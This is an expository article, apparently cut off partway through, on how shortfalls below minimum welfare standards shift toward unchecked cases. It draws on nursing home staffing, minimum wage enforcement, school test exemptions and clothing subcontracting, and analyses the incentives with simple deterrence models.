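# How welfare shortfalls move to unmonitored cases when a minimum standard is checked by sampling, inspection or self-report

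## Welfare floors and the ways compliance is checked

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare, service or resources that every case in some population must reach. The cases may be people, places or periods of time. For example, a floor may require that every pupil has a textbook, that every flat has running water, or that a nursing home provides some hours of nursing every day. Governments, charities and firms set floors where they think a good result in one case cannot make up for a bad result in another. Few of them can check every case, so they inspect some or ask the provider for figures, and infer whether the rest meet the floor. The provider often has a fair idea which cases will be checked.

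Nurse staffing in American nursing homes is an everyday example of a welfare floor. Federal regulations require a home to have a registered nurse on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day, seven days a week, unless it holds a waiver. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates these homes, adopted a much higher floor of a registered nurse on site around the clock and 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day. CMS never enforced it. Two district courts struck it down, Congress suspended it until 2034, and CMS then repealed it from February 2, 2026, in a rule that also restored the eight-hour minimum (Federal Register, 2025).

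Each day at each nursing home is one case. If the floor is eight hours of registered nurse cover a day and a home provides only five on a Sunday, the shortfall (the amount by which the case lies below the floor) is three hours. The home's management is the allocator, meaning any person, organisation or program that divides resources among cases in pursuit of some objective, such as a lower wage bill. A check is any test of whether a case meets the floor. An inspection is a check on site, and an audit is a check of records or decisions. A case is monitored if somebody can check it, and unmonitored if nobody can or if in practice nobody will. The sampling frame is the list of cases from which a checker picks the ones to test.

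The checking probability is the allocator's estimate of the chance that somebody will check a given case. The estimate matters because allocators act on what they believe. For example, a manager who wrongly believes that inspectors never come on Sundays will plan the rota around that belief.

### A floor is a claim about every case

If a case receives w and the floor is f, its shortfall is max(0, f − w). An allocator meets the floor only if the shortfall is zero in every case. A surplus in one case counts as a shortfall of zero, so it cannot offset a shortfall in another, as it could in an average.

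New York's statute, published by the State Senate as *Nursing home staffing levels*, sets a minimum of 3.5 hours of care per resident per day, but compliance "shall be determined quarterly" from a daily average. Suppose a home with a constant number of residents provides 3.7 hours on each weekday and 3.0 hours on Saturdays and Sundays. Its weekly total is 24.5 hours per resident, an average of 3.5 a day. The home therefore complies every quarter, even though its residents receive half an hour less than the minimum each Saturday and Sunday.

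Whether that home has violated the minimum depends on what counts as a case. The public broadcaster BTPM (2022) reported a dispute over this while the state was writing its regulations. Critics wanted the health department to enforce the minimum daily and worried especially about weekends and holidays. The department answered that the statute refers to quarterly compliance. If a case is one home over one quarter, the department is right and the home in the example has no shortfall. But residents need care each day. One Texas ombudsman, an official who takes up residents' complaints, told federal investigators that problems arising at weekends wait until the next working day.

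A pass rate fails for a similar reason. HHS OIG's *Some Nursing Homes’ Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns* (2020), a study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, covers the daily hours that 12,862 homes reported. It tested them against the eight-hour rule and a companion rule that some licensed nurse be present around the clock. In 2018, 943 homes reported at least 30 days below one or both requirements, 900 reported 16 to 29 such days, and 5,127 reported between 1 and 15. A regulator who passed every home with fewer than 30 bad days would therefore announce a pass rate of about 93 percent. Only about 46 percent of the homes reported no bad day. (The true position may be somewhat better, since the reports leave out unpaid hours that salaried nurses work, and for that reason HHS OIG did not declare any home in violation.)

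CMS also publishes a staffing rating of one to five stars, which it calculates from quarterly averages. Its staff told HHS OIG that the rating should reflect the general level of care in a home, but it is a poor guide to staffing on any given day. Among homes with five stars for registered nurses, the least consistent fifth reported staffing below the five-star level on 42 percent of days.

### Strict priority and its reach

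Some philosophers give floors strict, or lexical, priority over total welfare, meaning that no gain in total welfare, however large, justifies leaving a case below the floor when the allocator could have lifted it. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, attributes this view to most contemporary sufficientarians, who think that justice is first of all a matter of people having enough, but he rejects it as excessive. If "enough" is 100 units of some good, strict priority ranks lifting one person from 99 to 100 above any benefit to any number of people who already have 100. Knight would weigh sufficiency against other values instead, while Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, defends lexical priority in some cases and weighted priority in others. These views concern how an allocator ought to rank outcomes. An allocator that gives the floor strict priority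 in its own ranking needs no checks, but one that merely complies will honour that priority only where a shortfall could bring a penalty and will pursue its own objective elsewhere.

*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, a paper in welfare economics, points out that the standard inequality-averse measures of social welfare contain no threshold, so they cannot give priority to people below one. Anyone who wants a floor has to add it separately and decide what to do when not everyone can reach it. One rule is to maximise the number of people who have enough. Knight sets out the objection that this rule favours a small benefit to someone just under the threshold over a large benefit to someone far below it. The alternative is to bring people as close to the threshold as possible. Checkers face the same choice when they report results, because a pass rate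 counts a home with seven hours of nursing and a home with none as the same failure.

### Sampling, inspection and self-report

Sampling means testing some of the cases on a list (the sampling frame), usually picked at random, to estimate how common shortfalls are across the whole list. The federal inspector general used it to check the staffing reports in a June 2026 audit, HHS OIG's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information*. Of 100 sampled items, 45 contained nurse hours that the homes could not support, from which the auditors estimated about 938,000 unsupported hours across the sampling frame for March 2024, or 5 percent of the total. Such a sample gives a rate but doesn't identify most of the cases with shortfalls, and it gives no information about cases missing from the frame. It also measures only what the auditors test. Here they tested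 whether records supported the reported hours, so a home that truthfully reported three hours on a Sunday would have passed.

Inspectors can talk to residents and notice things that nobody thought to record, such as an unanswered call light. They cannot see the home at other times, and their presence may change what they find. Care-home inspections supply some of the best evidence of that effect. Inspections also depend on sending inspectors to the right places. According to HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Staffing Data To Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes*, CMS tells state inspectors which homes report days with no registered nurse, but not which homes report days with some registered-nurse hours but fewer than the required eight. HHS OIG recommended that CMS share the full list of apparent violations, but CMS did not concur.

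Under self-report, the regulated party supplies the data used to check its own compliance. For example, nursing homes submit the hours of each member of their care staff to the federal Payroll-Based Journal, and New York uses those records to decide whether a home has met the state minimum. The main advantage is that the journal covers every home on every day of the year, which no inspectorate could do. But the regulator sees only what the home enters. Even when the entries are honest, the regulator has to use them properly. In 2018, CMS held daily figures but did not use them to enforce the daily requirement.

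Regulators usually combine these methods. The public ratings of American nursing homes draw on state inspections, payroll data and measures of care quality that come largely from the homes. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, a study of those ratings, cites earlier findings of substantial underreporting on at least some of the quality measures. Combining methods helps when one covers what another misses, but it helps much less when they miss the same problems, as when inspectors use the homes' own reports to decide which homes to inspect.

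Each of these methods judges the whole from a part. Bevan and Hood (2006) made this point in *What's measured is what matters*, about the English health service, where the government of the 2000s managed hospitals through numerical targets backed by heavy sanctions. They argue that managing this way means assuming that the measured part can represent the rest, and that measurement errors and gaming by managers do not matter.

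The general form of the worry is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote his original version, which was that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten this to the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law describes only a tendency. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive conditions under which hard pursuit of a proxy still maximises the real goal, and others under which it drives the goal to its minimum.

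### Unnoticed, chosen and displaced shortfalls

A home might have a registered nurse for eight hours each weekday and four hours each weekend day, with inspectors visiting only on weekdays. This rota could have come about in at least three ways.

The weekend nurse may be leaving at midday without the manager's knowledge, in which case the shortfall is unnoticed and nobody chose it. Or the manager could afford eight hours every day but chooses to pay for only four at weekends because nobody will find out. A third possibility is that the home has 48 nurse-hours a week and cannot get more. Without inspections, the manager would spread them evenly, at just under seven hours a day. Because inspectors come on weekdays, the manager schedules eight hours on each of those days, which leaves four for each weekend day. This is displacement, a shortfall that arises or grows in unmonitored cases because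 somebody checks the monitored ones. Here it increases the weekend shortfall from a little over one hour a day to four, while the weekly total stays the same.

The rota is identical each time. The histories come apart only when the checking changes.

| History | Inspectors announce weekend visits | Weekday inspections stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | Weekends stay at four hours until somebody discovers the gap | Nothing changes |
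| Chosen | Weekends rise to eight hours | Weekends stay at four hours and weekdays fall |
| Displaced | Weekends rise and weekdays fall, unless the home finds more nurses | Weekends rise to almost seven hours and weekdays fall to the same level |

Calling a shortfall chosen or displaced is a causal claim, so it needs evidence that the allocator responded to checking. That evidence can come from a change in the inspection rules or from comparison with an independent measure. An independent measure is data on the same outcome that the allocator does not produce and cannot time its conduct to, such as satellite readings or covert purchases. To establish displacement, the investigator must also show that unmonitored cases are worse off than they would have been with no checking anywhere, which is harder than showing that they are worse off than monitored cases.

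Nursing homes report staffing shortfalls much more often on weekends, but the data don't settle why. Weekends make up 29 percent of the week, yet they accounted for 65 percent of the days on which homes reported staffing below the federal requirements in 2018. *NY nursing homes fell short of staffing standards*, an analysis of 2025 payroll data by the independent website PBJ320, puts 78.4 percent of New York's weekend records below 3.5 hours, against 48.6 percent of weekday records. The difficulty of filling weekend shifts could alone explain a good deal of this pattern. New York checks a quarterly average, so a home can pass despite a weekend gap, but it has no reason to create one, since moving an hour from Sunday to Tuesday leaves the average unchanged. Nearly half of weekday records are also below the line, so a lack of staff, or unwillingness to pay for them, must account for much of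 the shortfall.

A 2018 rule change comes closer to showing a response. That April, CMS announced that any home reporting seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse would drop to one star for staffing. HHS OIG found that by the end of the year, 27 percent fewer homes reported that many days without a nurse, while 7 percent more reported days with some nurse time but less than the required eight hours, which the new penalty did not cover. HHS OIG considered the two trends together an overall improvement, and it is probably right, since a few hours with a nurse are better than none. The timing suggests that homes reacted to the penalty's threshold, but the comparison has no group of homes outside the policy, and some of the change may be in reporting rather than staffing. The figures are not evidence of displacement, which would require finding that the extra hours came out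 of days that had previously met the floor.

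## How an allocator decides which cases to leave below the floor

In the simplest model, whether an allocator leaves a case below the floor depends on three quantities. The gain, g, is how much better the allocator does by its own objective if it misses the floor in that case. The penalty, F, is what it loses if a check finds the shortfall. The third is the checking probability, p. Missing the floor brings in g for certain and costs F with probability p, so on average the allocator comes out ahead by g − pF. It therefore meets the floor only if

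p × F ≥ g.

For example, suppose a nursing home saves $300 by sending its registered nurse home early on a Sunday, and would pay a $5,000 fine if an inspector found out. The home breaks even if the chance of an inspection that day is 6 percent. If the manager thinks inspectors come on one Sunday in fifty, the expected fine is only $100, so the manager sends the nurse home.

The condition comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. His p is the probability of conviction, which is lower than the probability of a check if inspectors overlook shortfalls or regulators let them pass. Becker also allowed for attitudes to risk. An allocator that dislikes risk will meet the floor even when pF is a little below g, while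 one that enjoys risk will meet it only when pF is somewhat above g. The examples below assume that the allocator is neutral about risk and that checks never miss a shortfall.

If only the product pF matters, the cheapest policy is to check almost nobody and impose enormous penalties, as Becker showed for risk-neutral offenders. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, and an allocator can't lose more than it has. Severe penalties also affect how far people fall below the floor, as discussed later.

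### The condition applied to the minimum wage

Governments enforce the minimum wage in roughly this way. Suppose a firm underpays a worker by $1, and detection would cost it k dollars in total, including the back pay. Then g is 1 and F is k, so the firm has a financial reason to comply only if the probability of detection is at least 1/k. If the only penalty is repaying the missing wages, k is 1, and the firm has no financial reason to comply unless detection is certain.

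Stansbury (2025), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage*, collected data on what violators pay and estimated that typical American firms would need to expect a 47 to 83 percent chance of detection by the Department of Labor for compliance to be more profitable than violation. Her working paper, *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK* (2024), gives 44 to 56 percent for typical British firms. According to the working paper, the American figures are high because few firms that are caught pay a substantial penalty. Of 160,992 federal investigations since 2005 in which firms owed back wages, only 6.5 percent ended in a civil penalty, and only 1.4 percent in a penalty larger than the wages owed. Officials demanded liquidated damages, a further sum equal to the back pay, in fewer than 1 percent of cases before 2012 but in more than 30 percent by 2022–2023.

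Penalties also vary widely between industries. The Department of Labor can embargo goods made in violation of the law, which may cost a firm many times the usual fine. It used this power in 43 percent of cases involving textile, clothing and leather firms and in 0.15 percent of cases elsewhere. Two firms that underpay by the same amount can therefore face very different values of F.

Stansbury concludes that for many firms the chance of detection is well below what the condition requires, and would stay there even with a realistic increase in the number of investigators. She recommends higher penalties as well. The calculation leaves out damage to a firm's reputation, which matters more to a well-known retailer than to an obscure subcontractor. It also shows only which firms have a financial incentive to comply. Actual compliance can differ, because some employers underpay by mistake and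 others presumably pay the minimum because they think they should. But she cites studies of American states in which higher penalties reduced violations, so at least some employers seem to make a similar calculation.

### An agency with 1,000 recipients

An employer decides about its own workers, but many floors bind an agency that divides a budget among a large number of people. Suppose an agency has 12,000 units of help to distribute, such as hours of home care. It has 1,000 recipients, and the floor is 10 units each. In the agency's own objective a unit counts 1 if it goes to a recipient and 3 if the agency spends it on something else. (The agency's managers may earn a bonus for some other service, for instance.)

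If the agency meets the floor for everyone, it gives out 10,000 units and has 2,000 left for other purposes. Its objective comes to 10,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 3 = 16,000.

Now suppose the regulator will check 200 recipients and the agency knows which ones. It gives those 200 people their 10 units each and gives everyone else nothing. That uses only 2,000 units, so the objective rises to 2,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 3 = 32,000. All 200 checks pass, so measured compliance is 100 percent even though true compliance is 20 percent.

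The agency gains 20 for each person it leaves with nothing, because it moves 10 units from a use worth 1 per unit to a use worth 3. With a penalty of 200 for each recipient found below the floor, it will serve a recipient only if p, the chance that a shortfall is found, is at least 20/200, or 0.1. The 200 people on the list have a p of 1, ten times that threshold, and the other 800 have a p of zero.

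The regulator could protect everyone with the same 200 checks. If it picks recipients at random and keeps the choice secret, each has a 0.2 probability of being checked. The expected penalty for leaving someone out is then 40, twice the gain, so the agency serves all 1,000, and even 100 checks would be enough to achieve this.

Partial secrecy may not help much. Suppose the agency doesn't know exactly whom the regulator will check but has worked out, perhaps from past inspections, that some recipients are more likely to be chosen. Say 375 people have a checking probability of 0.5 and the other 625 have one of 0.02, which still adds up to 200 checks on average. The agency serves the 375. The expected penalty for not serving each of the others is only 4, so it leaves all 625 with nothing. About 188 of the 200 checks will fall on people it serves, and a regulator who counts passes will report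 compliance of about 94 percent when the true figure is 37.5 percent.

| Checks | How the agency sees them spread | Recipients below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 people at p = 1, 800 at p = 0 | 800 |
| 200 | 375 people at p = 0.5, 625 at p = 0.02 | 625 |
| 200 | Everyone at p = 0.2 | 0 |
| 50 | Everyone at p = 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 500 people at p = 0.1, 500 at p = 0 | 500 |

### When there are too few checks for everyone

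The advice reverses when there are only 50 checks, as the last two rows of the table show. Spreading them evenly gives each recipient a checking probability of 0.05 and an expected penalty of 10, which is half the gain, so the agency serves nobody and pays the occasional penalty. If the regulator announces that all 50 checks will fall at random among 500 named people, each of them has a checking probability of 0.1, which is just enough to protect them, but the other 500 get nothing.

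Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applied this reasoning to school examinations. Educators worry that high-stakes tests lead teachers to cover only what is on the test. Lazear used the example of deterring drivers from speeding to show that the best rule depends on how hard learning is and how much monitoring costs. Where learning is hard, he argued, it is better to announce exactly what the test will require. A pupil who finds studying very hard may give up if the test could cover anything in the syllabus, but will learn five topics if the teacher names them. Naming those topics does not reduce what the pupil learns about the rest, because the pupil would not have studied them anyway.

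Around the same time, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) independently found a more general version. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, they imagine a population of 100. Fifty people obey the law whatever the police do, and the other fifty will offend unless they are sure of being caught. The police can't tell the two groups apart and can check only 50 people. If they check at random, everyone has a one-in-two chance of being checked, which deters none of the would-be criminals, so 50 people offend. If half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye colour is unrelated to criminality, the police can do better by announcing that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes. Then only the 25 blue-eyed would-be criminals offend.

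In general, the best way to allocate checks depends on how the share of people who offend changes with the level of checking. If that share falls steeply at first and then flattens, the first few checks on anyone deter the most people, and the police should spread checks evenly. If it stays high and then drops, light checking is mostly wasted, and they should concentrate their checks on some people. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, one that they check heavily and one that they check lightly or not at all. The agency's case is extreme because everyone is below the floor until p reaches 0.1, and then nobody is. A regulator that has enough checks for an average p of 0.1 should therefore spread them evenly, and one that has fewer should protect as many people as possible at exactly 0.1.

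### If everyone has a right to the floor

Concentrating checks looks like a good policy if the aim is to minimise the number of violations, as in the crackdown model. But a floor applies to every case, and 50 checks are too few to make all the cases meet it, however the regulator spreads the checks.

A regulator limited to 50 checks should probably still publish the announced list. In this example the list makes nobody worse off, since the 500 people left off it would also have received nothing if the checks had been spread evenly. But the regulator should describe the result as a floor only for the 500 people on the list, because clean checks there are no evidence about anyone else.

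Concentration also raises a question of fairness. Eeckhout and colleagues point out that crackdowns are arbitrary because they single out groups no more prone to crime than others. In policing, the people with a grievance are those who get extra attention, but with a welfare floor they are the people nobody checks. The Belgian traffic police that Eeckhout and colleagues studied rotate their announced speed checks among stretches of road and times of day, so that no group of drivers is always the target. Rotation helps with a welfare floor if the benefit lasts. For example, a regulator could check textbooks in half the schools this year and in the other half next year, and pupils would keep the books. Rotation helps much less with home care, because someone who gets the minimum only in alternate months is below the floor for half the year.

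A better response is to change the numbers so that full protection is affordable. If the gain is the same in every case, K checks can protect N people only if

K × F ≥ N × g.

With 50 checks and a penalty of 200, the left side is 10,000, and with 1,000 people and a gain of 20, the right side is 20,000. The regulator can make the two sides equal by doubling the number of checks, doubling the penalty, or halving the gain, for example by paying the agency for each recipient it serves. Regulators can easily overlook the gain because they tend to think first about inspections and fines.

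Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who divides a good among several agents but can audit only some of them. Unlike in the agency example, the recipients are the ones who may cheat, by claiming that they should get more than the principal would want to give them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with an allocation that deliberately departs from the principal's ideal division in order to get honest reports.

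Spreading checks evenly is also the wrong choice when the agency gains more from leaving out some recipients than others. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 recipients live in remote places and are expensive to serve, so the agency gains 60 by leaving each of them out, compared with 20 for each of the others. With 200 checks spread evenly, the expected penalty for leaving out any recipient is 40, which is enough to protect the other 900 but not the remote 100. To be protected, each recipient needs a checking probability of at least g/F, the agency's gain from leaving them out divided by the penalty. That is 0.3 for the remote recipients and 0.1 for the others, which takes only 30 + 90 = 120 checks. This fits Lazear's conclusion that incentives should be concentrated on those whose costs of action are high. The people most expensive to serve are the most likely to fall below the floor, and a simple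 random sample gives them no extra protection.

A regulator rarely knows g for each case, but it can make a reasonable guess from the resources each case takes to serve. A recipient who takes two hours to reach is more tempting to drop than one who lives next door. If the regulator can't guess, it makes sense to set p high enough for the most resource-intensive case it thinks likely.

### Flat penalties and deep shortfalls

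So far the penalty has been the same for a shortfall of any size. Suppose the checking probability is 0.02, so that the expected penalty for leaving a recipient below the floor is 4. Holding back one unit gains the agency only 2, which is less than the expected penalty, but holding back all ten gains it 20. The agency will therefore give a recipient either ten units or none. It has no reason to give nine, because the expected penalty would be the same as for giving nothing.

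If a thief loses his hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Stigler (1974) used this example in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* to explain the need for marginal deterrence, an additional penalty for making an offence worse. He thought that both the punishment and the chance of detection should increase with the gravity of the offence. The chance of detection may increase as a shortfall grows even if the rules stay the same, since a person who receives nothing is more likely to complain than one who is an hour short.

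The obvious alternative to a flat penalty is to charge for each missing unit. This helps if the agency gains less from each further unit it takes from the same person. Suppose it gains 3.8 from the first unit it takes from a recipient, 3.4 from the second, and so on down to 0.2 from the tenth. The total is still 20. With a charge of 20 per missing unit, the agency would pay 200 for a recipient who gets nothing, the same as under a flat penalty of 200.

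| Checking probability | Flat penalty of 200 | Charge of 20 per missing unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Each recipient gets 0 units | Each recipient gets 3 units |
| 0.1 | Each recipient gets 10 units | Each recipient gets 5 units |

At a checking probability of 0.05, the per-unit charge has an expected cost of 1 for each unit the agency withholds. The agency withholds the seven units that each gain it more than 1 and leaves the other three. Under the flat penalty, its expected cost is 10 and it withholds all ten. At a probability of 0.1, the flat penalty is just large enough to deter any shortfall. Under the per-unit charge, the expected cost rises to 2 per unit, and the agency still withholds five.

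A flat penalty is better than a charge per unit of shortfall at preventing shortfalls altogether, but worse at limiting the size of those that remain. The choice between them depends on whether the regulator can fund enough checks to deter everyone, and on whether the priority is how many people reach the floor or how far below it the rest fall. A regulator that can raise its maximum penalty could add a per-unit charge to the flat penalty and get some of both effects.

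The minimum wage penalties described above mostly work like a charge per unit of underpayment, because back pay and liquidated damages both rise in proportion to the amount withheld. A firm must therefore expect the same chance of being penalized to be deterred from a small underpayment as from a large one. Such penalties do little to limit how far a firm underpays, because each additional dollar withheld is as profitable as the first. To change that incentive, penalties would have to rise faster than the underpayment.

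A penalty can also stay the same however many people are affected. Suppose the regulator checks each recipient with probability p = 0.2 but charges the agency a single penalty of 200 if it finds any shortfalls. The chance of finding at least one of n shortfalls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a formula that Stigler applied to habitual criminals. If the agency leaves out one person, it gains 20 and expects to pay 40. If it leaves out nine, the chance of detection is 87 percent, so it gains 180 and expects to pay 173. Each further person adds 20 to the gain but little to the expected penalty, so the agency leaves out all 1,000 recipients and gains 20,000 for a penalty of 200. If the regulator charged 200 for each shortfall it found, the agency would expect to lose money on every person it left out and would leave out no one.

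Some real penalties do not increase once a shortfall passes a set threshold. The 2018 one-star penalty for American nursing homes applied from the seventh day without a registered nurse, and an eighth day brought no further loss of stars.

### When protecting one person harms another

In the agency example, the unchecked recipients get nothing, but the checks didn't cause that. Without checks, the agency would have spent all 12,000 units elsewhere, for an objective of 36,000, and none of the 1,000 recipients would have received anything. The units that go to the 200 people on the list come out of the agency's other spending, so the agency chose the shortfalls among the other 800 and did not displace them from the 200.

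Displacement can occur only if monitored and unmonitored cases compete for the same resources and the allocator would otherwise have given the unmonitored ones something. For example, an allocator has 40 units to divide among four people, A, B, C and D. It cares about C and D four times as much as about A and B, so their weights are 1, 1, 4 and 4. It maximises the sum of each person's weight times the logarithm of that person's share. The logarithm makes each additional unit count for less the more a person already has, so the allocator gives everyone something. The best division is proportional to the weights, which gives 4, 4, 16 and 16 units.

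Now a regulator sets a floor of 8 but enforces it only for A. The allocator gives A 8 units and divides the remaining 32 among the others in proportion to their weights, which add up to 9.

| Person | Weight | No floor enforced | Floor of 8 enforced for A | Floor of 8 enforced for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3.56 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 14.22 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 14.22 | 12 |

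Checking on A pushes B, who was already below the floor, further below it. This is true displacement, but it is fairly small. B supplies only 0.44 of the 4 units that A gains, and C and D, who are well above the floor, supply the rest. The total shortfall of A and B falls from 8 units to 4.44, so checking has not done more harm than good, even though B's share dropped.

The size of the displacement depends on who else shares the budget. If many people are well above the floor, most of what the monitored cases gain comes from them. If no one is, all of it comes from the unmonitored cases, as in the nursing home with a fixed 48 nurse-hours a week.

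Enforcing the floor for A also increases the allocator's gain from neglecting B. If B were the only person with a floor, missing it would raise the allocator's objective by 0.37. Once A has 8 units, meeting B's floor as well means taking more from C and D, who have already given some up, so the gain from missing it rises to 0.55. Suppose the expected penalty is 0.45 for each person below the floor. That is enough to protect either A or B alone, but when both have a floor, the allocator meets one and misses the other. A penalty that works when a regulator tests it on one group may therefore not work when the floor extends to everyone.

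In the crackdown model of Eeckhout and colleagues, each citizen decides separately whether to offend, and the results depend on people being unable to move easily from the heavily checked group to the other, as when the groups are defined by eye colour. An allocator that controls both groups can move the shortfall from one to the other, which limits how far the results carry over.

### When displacement does not occur

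If each case has its own budget, the allocator can't take from one to pay for another. A grant that a school may spend only on its own textbooks has this effect, as long as the school can't cut its other spending on them. The allocator has no need to take from other cases if it can get more resources at a steady price, for instance by hiring another nurse. The nurse's wages then come out of profits and not out of another resident's care. Displacement also doesn't happen when the whole cost comes out of some other use of the money, as in the agency example. Unmonitored people may still be below the floor in all these situations, but checking doesn't make them worse off.

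Checks protect more people when treating people differently costs too much. A school that cooks one lunch for all its pupils can't easily serve a worse one to the pupils no inspector will ask. Suppose the agency with 1,000 recipients has to treat them all alike. It knows which 200 the regulator will check, and the penalty is again 200 for each one found below the floor. If it serves nobody, it pays 40,000 in penalties and ends up with −4,000. If it serves everyone, it ends up with 16,000. So it serves everyone, and the 200 checks protect all 1,000 people even though the agency knew who would be checked.

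This lasts only while running two systems would cost more than the agency would gain by serving only the 200 people on the list. That gain is 16,000 in its objective, or 20 for each of the other 800.

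## People and places left out of the checked population

The agency in the last section had 1,000 recipients, and the regulator had a list of all of them. Many real sampling frames have gaps. Suppose the regulator's list names only 800. Checking 200 of those at random gives everyone on the list a checking probability of 0.25, which is more than enough to protect them. Anyone missing from the list has a checking probability of zero, so the agency can leave out the other 200 and still pass every check. A bigger penalty doesn't help them, because the agency's chance of being penalized for leaving them out is still zero.

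The agency can gain even more if it has some control over the list. It gains 20 from each person it leaves with nothing, so it profits from removing a recipient from the list whenever that costs less than 20. For instance, it might reclassify the person as ineligible or hand the case to a contractor. The checks will also look more thorough as the list shrinks, since 200 checks cover half of a list of 400 names.

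Most gaps in the checked population arise innocently. An instrument can measure only where it is placed, and a pupil in hospital can't sit a test. But an allocator can move shortfalls into a gap however it arose, and can often make the gap bigger.

| Source of the gap | Who or what the checks miss | What an allocator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Pupils excused from a test | Excuse more of the weak ones |
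| Minimum group size | Groups with too few members to count | Set the minimum higher |
| List of approved sites | Subcontractors' factories | Send work to them |
| Fixed instruments | Places the instruments cannot register | Clean up only near the instruments, or put them where it is already clean |
| Samples taken by the checked party | Bad results, which extra samples dilute | Keep sampling until the average passes |

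Worse conditions outside the frame show that protection is weaker there, but not necessarily that checking displaced the shortfall.

### Pupils who do not sit the test

Many school systems set a minimum standard, test pupils against it and rate each school by the share who pass. Suppose a school needs a 70 percent pass rate, and 68 of its 100 pupils would pass. If the school gets three of its weakest pupils excused from the test, its pass rate rises to 70.1 percent (68 of 97), although no pupil has learned more.

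In the 1990s, Texas rated schools on their test pass rates, under a system that became the blueprint for the federal No Child Left Behind Act. Deming (2016) describes how schools can raise their scores by classifying weak pupils as eligible for special education, exempting them in other ways, or encouraging them to drop out. Texas counted the pass rates of separate ethnic groups and of poor pupils as well as the overall rate. Exempting a weak pupil therefore helped a school more if the pupil's group was holding down the school's rating than if the group was safely above the required pass rate. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Cullen and Randall Reback tested for strategic exemption by comparing changes in exemption rates between groups within the same school, and found a moderate amount of it. A general rise in diagnoses of learning disabilities could not easily explain this,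 since it would have affected groups whether or not they mattered to the rating.

Schools can also keep pupils away on test day by suspending them. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes a study in which the economist David Figlio looked for this in Florida's suspension records. He collected 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. In each incident the school suspended two pupils, so he could compare how it punished weak and strong pupils for the same trouble. Weak pupils were suspended for 2.35 days on average, against 1.91 for strong pupils. The gap existed all year, but it grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades whose results counted.

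The weaker pupil may sometimes have behaved worse, but it is hard to see why that would happen more in test weeks, and only in some grades. Another education researcher, Jay Greene, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal. Florida's education department replied that the incentive no longer existed because the state had rewarded schools for improvement since 2002. That should help, because a weak pupil can improve as much as a strong one, but a school would still gain by keeping the pupils it expected to improve least out of the test.

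These pupils lost days of teaching because the test led to longer suspensions. If a school owes every pupil a full year of teaching, this is a small displacement. Exemptions are harder to judge, since a pupil who skips the test may be taught as well as before. The Texas research that Deming describes followed pupils to age 25. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, pressure to improve helped weak pupils, who later completed college more often and earned more. Schools trying to reach a higher rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting weak pupils, and those pupils later completed college less often and earned less. This is better evidence of displacement because it compares them with pupils whose schools were under less pressure, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the exemptions.

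States had similar choices under No Child Left Behind. *Accountability Games*, a paper on how states carried out the law, examines how generously they granted exemptions and accommodations to pupils with disabilities. It argues that such gaming, which is legal but defeats the law's purpose, is probably more common than lawbreaking.

### Groups too small to count

No Child Left Behind required each school to meet targets for every racial group, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. A group counted separately only if the school had enough pupils in it, and each state chose its own minimum. Such a rule makes statistical sense because one pupil having a bad day moves the pass rate by 20 percentage points in a group of five, but by only about three in a group of 30.

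But small groups can add up to many people. Suppose the minimum group size is 30 and a district has five schools, each with 500 pupils, of whom 25 have disabilities. None of the schools would be checked separately on its pupils with disabilities, so all 125 in the district would be left out of that check. They still count in their school's overall pass rate, but if all 25 at one school failed, its rate would fall by only five points, and a school with good results elsewhere could still meet the standard. In 2006, the Associated Press calculated that schools were leaving about 1.9 million pupils, or one in 14, out of the separate racial categories. Some audits of hiring algorithms have a similar rule, as a later section explains.

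These figures show only weaker protection. To establish displacement, a researcher would need evidence that schools moved teachers or money from groups just below the minimum to groups just above it. A state could also widen the gap by raising the minimum, even if schools changed nothing.

### Clothing orders sent to unlisted factories

Clothing buyers often require factories to pass an inspection before they make anything. The approved factories are then the sampling frame, and a supplier can take an order out of that frame by sending the work elsewhere. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured how often this happens, using the records of an Asian company that places orders with factories for buyers, nearly all of them North American. The records cover 32,477 orders from 226 factories between October 2013 and May 2014. Suppliers sent 36.4 percent of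 the orders to factories not on the company's list, without informing the buyer.

The company ran two separate checks. Building inspectors visited the listed factories, perhaps once a year. The company's own staff checked each order against its specification, at the subcontractor's factory if the supplier had subcontracted the order. So employees sent to check clothes, not building safety, were regularly inside buildings that no inspector had approved.

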